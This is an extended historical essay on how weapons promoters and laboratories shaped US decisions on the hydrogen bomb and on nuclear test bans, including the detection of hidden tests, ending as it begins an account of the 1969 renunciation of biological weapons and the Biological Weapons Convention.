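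The advisers doubted that the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, was worth having. The area that a bomb destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. In December, Lee DuBridge, an adviser who was president of Caltech, estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could deal with any realistic target as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more, so building one would mean forgoing eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

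The members also objected that nobody could use such a weapon only on military targets, and that it took the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. But the same report asked for more fissile material and more battlefield atomic weapons, and it backed the "booster", an atomic bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel.

All eight hoped to avoid the Super, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce it. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, that the United States could respond to a Soviet Super with atomic bombs, and that American restraint would set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not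 to develop or construct such weapons.

The report had several weaknesses. The committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and it did not explain why a Soviet atomic bomb was a reason to stop. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and he seems to have changed his mind within days under Conant's influence. McGeorge Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither man ever gave a solid reason to think Moscow would follow an American example.

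### How the promoters got round it

Rabi later regretted that the committee's members went home after their meeting. On 9 November the commissioners voted three to two against the Super. The promoters had now lost twice in the official process, and they turned to people outside it.

Strauss, who had been in the minority, wrote to Truman on 25 November. He argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds. McMahon and his chief aide, William Borden, had already sent the president a 5,000-word brief, in which they asked what moral line separated one Super from the 143 atomic bombs that could destroy the same 1,000 square miles. The question was fair, since the advisers wanted more atomic bombs. DuBridge replied that a bad moral position was no reason to take up a worse one. In January McMahon warned Truman that a Democrat on the Joint Committee would "sound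 off on the floor" of Congress unless the president approved the project.

The armed forces took longer to make a case for the bomb because they had not worked out what it was for. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the advisers in October that its chief value was psychological. Coffey writes in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that McMahon read the commission's report aloud to the Joint Chiefs, adding his own comments. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs declared that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

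Meanwhile Truman had given the question to a new group made up of Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it. The group included no scientists. Truman's naval aide had suggested that it consult people such as Oppenheimer and Conant, but it relied instead on agency staff who, in Bundy's account, kept to the agendas of their own departments. Acheson did hear Oppenheimer out, and afterwards asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

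The group met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal could not get on. Between the meetings, Johnson sent Truman a longer paper from the Joint Chiefs without going through the other two members. By 19 January Truman was saying that the paper made good sense.

Secrecy hurt the opponents more than the promoters. After the Washington Post reported the project in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. The people who would decide were already listening to the promoters, but the committee's members had failed to persuade most of them and could not appeal to anyone else. A poll taken around the time of the decision found 73% in favour of building the bomb. In the same poll, the public was almost evenly split on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow first, and by March 68% wanted to try. An open debate might have won a majority for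 Fermi and Rabi's position, though probably not for Conant's.

On 31 January 1950 the three men took Truman a recommendation to go ahead. At Johnson's insistence, Acheson had removed a passage that put off any decision on production. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when told that they could, he said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb. By then he had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had spied for Moscow. Coffey writes that Truman knew this when he made the January decision, but Galison and Bernstein find that he learned it the next day.

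### Would Truman have ordered it anyway?

Galison and Bernstein think that by the end of January the decision was "virtually inevitable", given Truman's inclinations, the mood in Congress and his trust in Acheson. They doubt that the scientists on either side swayed him. Coffey argues that even if the bomb's opponents had convinced Truman, it would have made no real difference, because a Soviet hydrogen bomb would eventually have set off a crash American programme.

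Truman had his own political reasons to pursue the hydrogen bomb and was certainly not controlled by the physicists. The communists had just won China, his critics accused his administration of weakness, and he would have found it very hard to explain turning down a weapon that Stalin might be building. He also had not packed the advisory committee with supporters, since its members still held their posts when he overruled them.

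But the question probably first reached Truman in October 1949, and it did so because the promoters took it to him. Without them, the natural response to the Soviet test would have been more and better atomic bombs, which the committee also wanted. The promoters also shaped the choice, so that by January it was between racing ahead and falling behind. Given that choice, most presidents would have decided as Truman did. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly on the evidence before him, but blames the process for never showing him a third option. The lobbying therefore probably had more effect on when the question was asked and how it was worded than on how Truman answered it.

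### What became of the two sides

The promoters had won an order to build the hydrogen bomb, but their design did not work. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. In November the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. DuBridge had assumed it would mean giving up eight.

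Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design, in which X-rays from an atomic bomb compress the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer supported it warmly and later called it "technically sweet". The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times the yield of the first atomic bombs. The committee's technical forecast had been sound, since the work took under three years.

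Adverse selection was much weaker among the bomb's builders than among the government's advisers. Many good physicists refused to join in 1950, and Teller complained that the committee's attitude was hurting recruitment. But the Korean War and a design that looked workable brought several opponents into the project, including Fermi and Hans Bethe, one of the leading theorists of the atomic bomb. Among the advisers, doubters left because the promoters pushed them out.

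In 1950 Borden wanted supporters of the bomb to fill vacancies at the commission. In the spring of 1952 several chemists who had backed the bomb wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer, and Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military advisory work. That summer the committee terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ran out, and Truman did not renew them.

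Teller had also fallen out with colleagues at Los Alamos and wanted a second weapons laboratory. Oppenheimer and Dean both objected, but it opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Two journalists soon credited Livermore with the hydrogen bomb, and the director of Los Alamos pointed out that his own laboratory had developed every successful one. Livermore mattered more later, because it gave the promoters a permanent institution for designing new weapons. It was still producing advocates when Reagan took up missile defence.

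Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953 and soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November Borden accused Oppenheimer of being, "more probably than not", a Soviet agent, partly because he had opposed the bomb. The commission held a hearing in April and May 1954. All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb in 1949, but so had five who testified for him. Teller said he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, dismissed the charge about opposing the bomb as irrelevant. But he wrote that anyone advising on such policy should be convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". The commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in June.

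This came more than four years after Truman's order, so it cannot explain the order. It affected later decisions, because any advisers who considered opposing the next weapon now knew they might be punished for it. Teller and Strauss kept their influence and later fought a ban on nuclear tests.

### The ban that nobody tried

The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have forbidden both developing and building the Super. Verifying it would not have required inspectors, whom Stalin was never going to admit. Nobody could be sure that a Super worked without testing it, and other countries could very probably detect a test from outside, as American aircraft had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. If Moscow broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs to retaliate with, which was at least some deterrent against cheating.

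Detection would have come late, since a country that tests a Super successfully already has a working design, although it must still turn that design into a weapon. Mike was the size of a house, and the United States needed another sixteen months to test a version that an aircraft could carry.

It would have been harder to agree on which tests broke the pledge. The committee wanted to keep the booster, which also burned fusion fuel. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton device built to a "layer cake" design by the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The website sakharov.space calls it the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, but many American experts say it was not a Super, because most of its power did not come from a large fusion stage. The two governments could have disagreed in good faith about whether such a test broke the pledge. Bundy suggests a simpler rule, that neither side set off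 a fusion explosion big enough for the other to detect. This would have allowed theoretical work, but it would probably have banned the American booster tests too.

Nobody in the government worked through such problems. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, and no sign that Acheson ever studied it.

A second chance came in 1952, when Acheson set up a panel on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer among its members, along with Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The panel proposed that the United States put off the Mike test and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban all tests of fusion weapons. Such a ban could prevent the weapon from being developed only if it came before the first successful test.

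Bush took the case to Acheson, who would not change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. By Galison and Bernstein's account, Truman himself wanted to delay Mike by a few days, until after the presidential election, and gave up when the commission's advisers said that even this would be too wasteful. (Bundy, who was the panel's secretary and so not a detached historian, says that Truman disliked the idea of a delay.)

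### Would restraint have been safe?

The physicist Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later concluded that the United States could have held back at little risk. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he considered what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice but the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. The Americans would still have had King, a 500-kiloton fission-only bomb, which they tested two weeks after Mike. Bethe had suggested such a bomb as a substitute for the Super, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014).

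The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have set off a crash American programme, which York estimated would have produced a Super between September 1955 and April 1956. The real Soviet Super came in November 1955, so in York's "worst plausible" case the two countries would have had the weapon within months of each other, and the Americans would have had many more atomic bombs in reserve. York thought it more likely that Soviet designers would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they would not have known that a better design existed. He thought the chance that restraint would have prevented the weapon altogether was well below even, but that it was worth a small risk.

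York's timetable depends on how the Americans found the design that worked. Bethe, defending Los Alamos against the charge of delay, described the discovery as a series of accidents and an inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller maintained that it followed naturally from earlier work. A programme begun in 1953 would probably have succeeded about when York says if Teller was right, but it might have taken much longer if Bethe was. The case for restraint would then rest on the atomic stockpile instead of on the dates. Bundy adds that no president who had renounced the Super could have survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough without terrible political damage.

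Evidence from the Soviet side also counts against the committee's majority. In the autumn of 1945, Stalin's secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about a superbomb, among other things. In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's order, the physicist Igor Tamm was told to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and he formed a group that included Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The atomic bomb still had first priority. So Lawrence and Alvarez were right that the Soviet Union was interested, but they had no good grounds for saying it might be ahead.

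*Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, from the American Institute of Physics, says Soviet leaders "did not need any persuasion". An article on EncycloSearch quotes Sakharov's later view that they would have seen any American renunciation as "a clever feint" or something worse. He was a weapons designer and did not sit in Stalin's councils, but his recollection fits the dates. It suggests that Conant and Oppenheimer's hope of leading by example was unlikely to be fulfilled.

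It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi, whose plan did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Stalin might have accepted a ban on tests, let his designers carry on, and broken it when they had a device to test. Even then, the ban could have delayed the weapon by a few years, and a Soviet test would have revealed the violation. Or he might have refused, which would have delayed Washington somewhat and given Truman a better public case for going ahead. Neither government ever raised the matter with the other.

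## The nuclear test ban: weapons laboratories as judges of their own work

On 24 June 1957 Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took three physicists to the White House to argue against a ban on nuclear tests. Two of them, Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The third, Mark Mills, headed the theoretical division at Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller had pressed for. Time magazine reported that they had 45 minutes with President Dwight Eisenhower. American and Soviet diplomats were in London discussing a suspension of tests. Without tests, Livermore could not prove that a new design worked.

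The public wanted a ban mostly because of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout comes mainly from fission, and most hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fission in a uranium casing around the fusion fuel. The physicists made fallout an argument for continuing the tests by telling Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would give him a "clean" bomb, with almost no fission and so almost no fallout.

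They reached Eisenhower through Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard them first, and Eisenhower later said he saw them because the committee asked him to. Senator Henry Jackson came back from Livermore talking of bombs "almost like Ivory Soap", according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

Eisenhower told his visitors that world opinion was against testing, and that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". But two days later he predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" to reporters. On 3 July a reporter asked what he had known in May, when he set the guidelines for the disarmament talks. He answered that he had known of a 90% cut in fallout and that Strauss expected 95% or 96%, but that nobody had then suggested bombs could be completely clean (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's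 News Conference*). His answer is unusually direct evidence of what promoters changed in a president's mind.

The appeal did not change Eisenhower's policy. He said the American offer to suspend tests still stood, "even if you suffered some scientific disadvantage". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had heard the same appeal and remained sceptical, wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position. The London talks failed in September, largely because the United States would suspend tests only if production of bomb material also ended, a condition the Soviet Union would not accept.

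Eisenhower also told the press that the scientists would want the Soviet Union to have the clean bomb once they had proved it. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Teller had stopped outside the Oval Office and asked an aide to tell the president that sharing it would be a bad idea.

### Was the clean bomb real?

Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. The clean designs planned for the 1958 Pacific tests weighed six tons and more than eight tons, far too heavy for the missiles the armed forces were about to buy. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that making a bomb cleaner would make it weaker, but Strauss ignored him. Livermore was also developing a small missile warhead that used enriched uranium, which gave more power for less weight but produced much more fallout.

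Even a bomb with no fission would have released neutrons that made the soil beneath it radioactive. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, Hans Bethe put this radioactivity at 1% or more of what an all-fission bomb of the same size would produce, so he saw no military point in reducing the bomb's own radioactivity below that level. Teller had named Livermore's Harold Brown as the person who knew most about clean weapons. When Bethe asked him, Brown was "very skeptical" that anyone could make a completely clean one.

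Teller and Lawrence were right, though, that more testing could produce much cleaner designs. Grams (2021) quotes an official at a White House meeting in September 1962, after testing had resumed, who described a new Livermore design called Ripple as "inherently clean". McGeorge Bundy, President John Kennedy's national security adviser, called it probably the most important technical development of that year's tests. But Teller and Lawrence misled Eisenhower about how soon such designs would arrive and how useful they would be, and the United States never deployed Ripple.

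### A second set of scientists

In August 1957 Eisenhower still relied heavily on Strauss. Strauss (1957), in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, wrote that the president had not wanted to decide on the next test series or the disarmament talks before hearing Strauss's view. Eisenhower had other scientists, including an advisory committee under Isidor Rabi that had met him in March, but they worked from a lower-ranking office and saw him only occasionally.

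The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October. On the 29th Rabi came to the Oval Office, with Strauss in the room, and proposed a defence against Soviet missiles. He thought Soviet warheads had a flaw that early American ones had shared, so that a 100-kiloton explosion within several miles of an incoming warhead would set it off early and weakly. He expected the Soviet designers to find the flaw if they kept testing, so he wanted the government to consider stopping all tests immediately. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records him saying that Eisenhower had made "a great mistake" in accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence. Eisenhower asked whether the two groups of scientists respected each other, and Rabi replied only that they had known each other for twenty years or more.

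Strauss questioned the study's assumptions and said the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Eisenhower told the scientists to meet and try to settle their differences. In November he appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his full-time science adviser, and moved Rabi's committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee.

The new committee mattered because it could check technical claims without relying on the commission that ran the laboratories. Bethe led a panel on whether a test ban could be verified, and briefed the National Security Council in the spring of 1958. He remembered that Dulles asked searching questions while most of the others sat in "stony silence". In April the committee advised that a halt after that summer's tests would preserve, for a few years, a technical lead that the United States would otherwise lose.

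These scientists were not neutral either. Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and his missile defence was as speculative as the clean bomb. But Eisenhower could now compare two sets of claims, and each side had a reason to find the other's mistakes. The arrangement depended on the president's support, and Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 after some of its members publicly opposed his projects.

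By the end of 1958 Teller was the one who complained about access. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, recorded that Teller expected any letter to the president to go to Killian and reach Eisenhower, if at all, as "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss, who had left the commission, suggested sending it through Eisenhower's staff secretary. Teller still had access to senior officials, since he was seeing Vice President Nixon that afternoon.

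### How to detect a hidden test

Teller wanted to tell Eisenhower that a ban would be unverifiable. Air samples and pressure waves reveal tests in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion mostly leaves only a tremor, which can resemble an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva and agreed on a network of about 180 control posts. They thought it could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, with on-site inspections for doubtful cases. Bethe said that Lawrence, one of the American delegates, "surprised us" by his willingness to accept a ban. Lawrence fell ill during the talks and died in August.

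The experts had data from only one properly contained underground explosion. That autumn, several more explosions in Nevada produced weaker signals than the experts had predicted, and Teller told Strauss that tests as large as 20 kilotons could escape detection. American officials soon showed the new data to the Soviet delegation, which suspected a trick.

Seismologists measure such signals by magnitude (m), on a scale where each extra unit means a tenfold larger wave. For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, they later found roughly that

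m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton gives 4.45 and ten kilotons give 5.2. The equivalent for Nevada is about m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y. The same bomb produces a weaker signal there, because hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the wave.

This difference had political consequences. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed to ban all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American officials took to mean about 20 kilotons. Solving for Y, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (4.75 − 3.92)/0.81 = 1.02, or about 11 kilotons, and the Kazakhstan formula gives log₁₀ Y = (4.75 − 4.45)/0.75 = 0.4, or 2.5 kilotons. So the limit would have been about eight times as strict for Soviet testers as American officials believed. Opponents of the treaty could say that it left Moscow free to test Hiroshima-sized bombs, and nobody yet had the data to correct them. In the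 1980s the same confusion helped President Ronald Reagan's administration accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit that it was probably respecting.

The threshold also determined how many inspections a treaty needed. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the limit by half a unit roughly triples the number of tremors to explain. More unexplained tremors meant more inspections by foreigners on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying.

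In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who also advised Livermore and had written a book with Teller, found that a tester could muffle the signal from a bomb by setting it off in a large enough cavity, because the walls move much less than if the bomb is packed in rock. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic wave by a factor of about 300. Bethe checked the theory, agreed with it, and had the embarrassing job of presenting it to the Soviet delegation. In 1966 an American test in a salt cavity weakened the wave by a factor of about 70. That lowers the magnitude by 1.85, so a one-kiloton explosion would register at 2.6 instead of 4.45.

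Latter had strong reasons to look for a loophole, and the one he found was real. But the cavity needed to muffle a one-kiloton explosion must be about 50 metres across and deep underground. The tester has to dig it and dispose of the spoil unnoticed, keep radioactive gas from leaking, and predict the yield correctly. Whether this made a treaty unsafe depended on how much a country could gain from a few small secret tests, which seismic data could not show.

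### The moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Eisenhower announced a suspension of American tests the day after the Geneva experts finished. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union conducted no tests from early November 1958 until September 1961, although they had no treaty and had not agreed on inspections.

George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian, told Eisenhower during the moratorium that a technical review had found no immediate need to resume testing, though testing would bring valuable progress in the long run. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he considered the suspension a political rather than a technical judgment.

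Research might have settled the detection dispute. Project Vela, an American programme, included plans for underground explosions to test what seismographs could detect. To prove that these were not secret weapon tests, the administration offered to let Soviet scientists examine the devices, which were of an obsolete design. The Joint Committee seemed to approve on a Friday in June 1960 but changed its mind by Monday, because its members feared that voters would think they were giving the Russians something for nothing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records John McCone, Strauss's successor, saying that every member would go along if "locked up in a room safe from public view". The planned explosions did not take place during the moratorium, and uncertainty about detection remained one of the best arguments against a treaty.

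Eisenhower left office without a test ban. In his farewell address on 17 January 1961, best known for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", he added that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Some scientists took this as an attack on all scientists. York later asked him whom he had meant, and by York's account Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

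The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a day or two's notice and fired its first test on 1 September 1961. Two months later it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. It had obviously been preparing for some time, and the American laboratories were caught unready. Teller had warned about secret violations, whereas the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. But the episode supported a related argument, that a country which keeps its laboratories and test site in order can break out of a ban faster than one that lets them decay.

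### What the 1963 treaty cost

Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came close to agreeing on a complete ban. Kennedy wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They could not agree on a number. In August 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States instead signed a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

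Teller testified against even this treaty, while Bradbury supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to it on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty has held well. Its parties could verify it with their own instruments, and they could keep developing weapons, so they had little reason to cheat. France and China did not sign, but both later stopped testing above ground, China last of all in 1980. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply. The treaty did very little to restrain weapons. The United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union almost 500. The treaty also removed the cause of most public alarm, so fewer people pressed for a complete ban.

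### Reliability, and who could judge it

President Jimmy Carter revived the proposal for a complete ban in 1977. By then detection had improved greatly, and Kincade observed in *Banning nuclear tests* that the dispute had moved from verification to whether American weapons would stay reliable. Outsiders could check claims about earthquakes, but almost none could check what the laboratories said about ageing warheads.

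At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, the Joint Chiefs' acting chairman, General David Jones, opposed the ban partly because the laboratory directors said they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without testing. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* shows that he then conceded that the directors had been judging a permanent ban, whereas the meeting was discussing one of three to five years. The Energy Department, which ran the laboratories, wanted the treaty to allow explosions of three to five kilotons. Defense Secretary Harold Brown thought a declared plan to resume testing would make it easier to keep laboratory staff.

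The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for the ban, sent its director to question the weapons designers. In the *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1978), he wrote that Michael May, a former director of Livermore, presented the laboratory's resistance as a painful necessity. The laboratory had apparently felt obliged to tell the Joint Chiefs, who were ready to accept a complete ban, that it would resist one. If so, the military relied on the laboratories' advice at least as much as the laboratories served the military's wishes.

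Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, opposed any limit on testing. But in a letter to a congressman that April, he wrote that with ample money, unrestricted materials and good non-nuclear tests, the stockpile could last "at least ten years" as it was, which was at least twice as long as the proposed treaty. Bradbury, who had run the same laboratory for 25 years, favoured the ban and almost snorted when he heard that people were using reliability testing as an argument against it. FAS found that the laboratories had never tested weapons chosen at random from the stockpile, which is what most people would take "reliability testing" to mean. Bradbury had been retired for eight years and no longer had a budget or a workforce to protect, so his evidence is more disinterested, though it may also be less current.

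The laboratories' better argument was that they needed tests to maintain their ability to design and develop weapons, which Agnew wrote was the most important reason to test. FAS called this irrelevant because it would count against almost any test ban, but it could still be true. Judging complicated weapons is partly a craft, and designers who never see a design fail may become overconfident. Livermore's warhead for the Polaris submarine missile was a good example. The laboratory finished it in a hurry around the 1958 moratorium and added a mechanical safety device to make up for a flaw. The device corroded, and in the mid-1960s engineers feared that a large share of the warheads would not go off. Supporters of a ban could answer that the fault was mechanical and that the hurry had caused it, but the fault had still left an important part of the American deterrent in doubt.

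In June 1978 Agnew and Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, met Carter to make their case. Agnew later said that they had "turned Carter around". That was probably an exaggeration, because Carter had already retreated from a permanent ban to a five-year one in May, though his negotiators cut this to three years in September. *Government Officials Since Eisenhower Have Seen Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban as Vital* (Burr, 2010) attributes the treaty's failure to both opposition within the government and the collapse of relations with Moscow. The laboratories were not solely responsible, but the treaty's other opponents could all cite their doubts.

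### Buying the laboratories' support

Congress forced a halt to American testing in 1992, and President Bill Clinton then wanted a permanent treaty. To get the laboratories to accept it, his administration offered them stockpile stewardship as a replacement for testing. The laboratories would take warheads apart to look for ageing, simulate explosions on the world's fastest computers, and study the physics with new machines. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that cost about $3.5 billion, and Los Alamos got a powerful X-ray machine for photographing mock warheads as they implode. Clinton also promised to consider leaving the treaty if the laboratories' directors could no longer vouch for an essential weapon.

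Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. He had paid heavily for backing, but Burr judges that he got "lukewarm support at best". In October 1999 the three laboratory directors told senators that stewardship was going well so far but that they could not guarantee it would succeed. As with poison gas in 1926, an unprepared White House faced opponents who had prepared. Republicans had forced an early vote before the administration had made a serious case, and the treaty failed by 48 votes to 51, when it needed two thirds.

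The directors' caution was honest, since nobody had run such a programme before. But the weapons have gone more than three decades without a nuclear test, and the laboratories have certified them every year. JASON, an independent panel of scientists, concluded in 2006 that most of the plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. This vindicates Bradbury on the main point, but it does not show that the laboratories' fears in 1978 were baseless, because they have since had tens of billions of dollars, and computers and instruments that did not exist then. Some critics proposed simply rebuilding old designs, which might have worked as well for far less money, but nobody tried it.

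### The ban as it stands

The 1996 treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, but not the possession or design of weapons. It takes legal effect only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it out of force. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

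The monitoring network works anyway. An organisation in Vienna runs about 300 stations that detect tremors, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gas. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The first, in October 2006, registered about magnitude 4.1, for which the Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of roughly a third of a kiloton. The last, in September 2017, registered magnitude 6.1, or about 160 kilotons. Both yields are approximate, because North Korea's rock and the depth of its tests differ from those in Kazakhstan. A station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon after the 2006 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test, so it had to rely on the tremor.

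Detection did not stop nuclear tests by North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never joined the test ban. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after each of the first few tests and tightened them later. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions over North Korea's missile launches.

Very small tests are harder to detect. During the 1958 moratorium, Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen safety experiments that each released less fission energy than a pound of TNT. The United States holds that the 1996 treaty forbids even these and allows only "subcritical" experiments, in which the plutonium never sustains a chain reaction. But the treaty does not define an explosion, and no seismograph in another country could detect experiments as small as those at Los Alamos. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield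 standard, and Russia denied it. Agnew wrote in 1978 that secret tests below five or ten kilotons had little military importance for either superpower. They could matter more to a country with fewer past tests to learn from, such as China, which has conducted about 45, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also said that Russia and China were testing secretly. China denied this and said it was keeping to its moratorium. President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for tests. The pressure to test had not come from a public finding by the laboratories that the stockpile was failing. In April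 Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to run the nuclear weapons agency, had told senators that he would not advise explosive testing.

In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and said it had muffled such explosions by using a cavity. Another official cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. China rejected the charge. The Vienna organisation reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said its data could not establish their cause because both were far below the 500-ton explosion it can reliably detect. Such a signal could come from a muffled nuclear explosion or a much smaller conventional blast.

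In such a case, the treaty allows inspectors to visit the site if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it.

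## Soviet biological weapons: a secret programme behind a signed treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, livestock or crops. The army would destroy its stocks whatever other countries did, and would continue only defensive research. Promoters of dangerous weapons had defeated the Geneva Protocol in 1926 and won approval for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but this time the government rejected a weapon it already had.

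The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists about thirty declassified papers that let historians follow the decision almost week by week. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review in the spring of 1969. He told his staff that it was important to stop saying "chemical and biological warfare", because the phrase lumped two separate programmes together. The first item of Nixon's formal decision abolished the term (US State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, 1969). Treating the programmes separately made the decision easier, because the armed forces valued their gas and could now keep it while giving up biological weapons.

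Biological weapons had few strong supporters in Washington. They act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and an epidemic could spread beyond the enemy. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and it had good reason to discourage a weapon that poor countries might be able to afford. One opponent, the biologist Matthew Meselson, knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard and sent him papers arguing for giving up the weapons. But Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, was already sceptical of the programme, so it is hard to say how much difference Meselson made.

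### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had presented a draft treaty on biological weapons that July. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but Nixon's announcement helped persuade them to accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. In March 1971 the Soviet Union proposed its own draft covering only biological weapons. That August the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and in December the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 110 votes to none. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

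Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* that the whole treaty is barely half as long as a single article of the later chemical weapons convention. It is short partly because it has no verification system.

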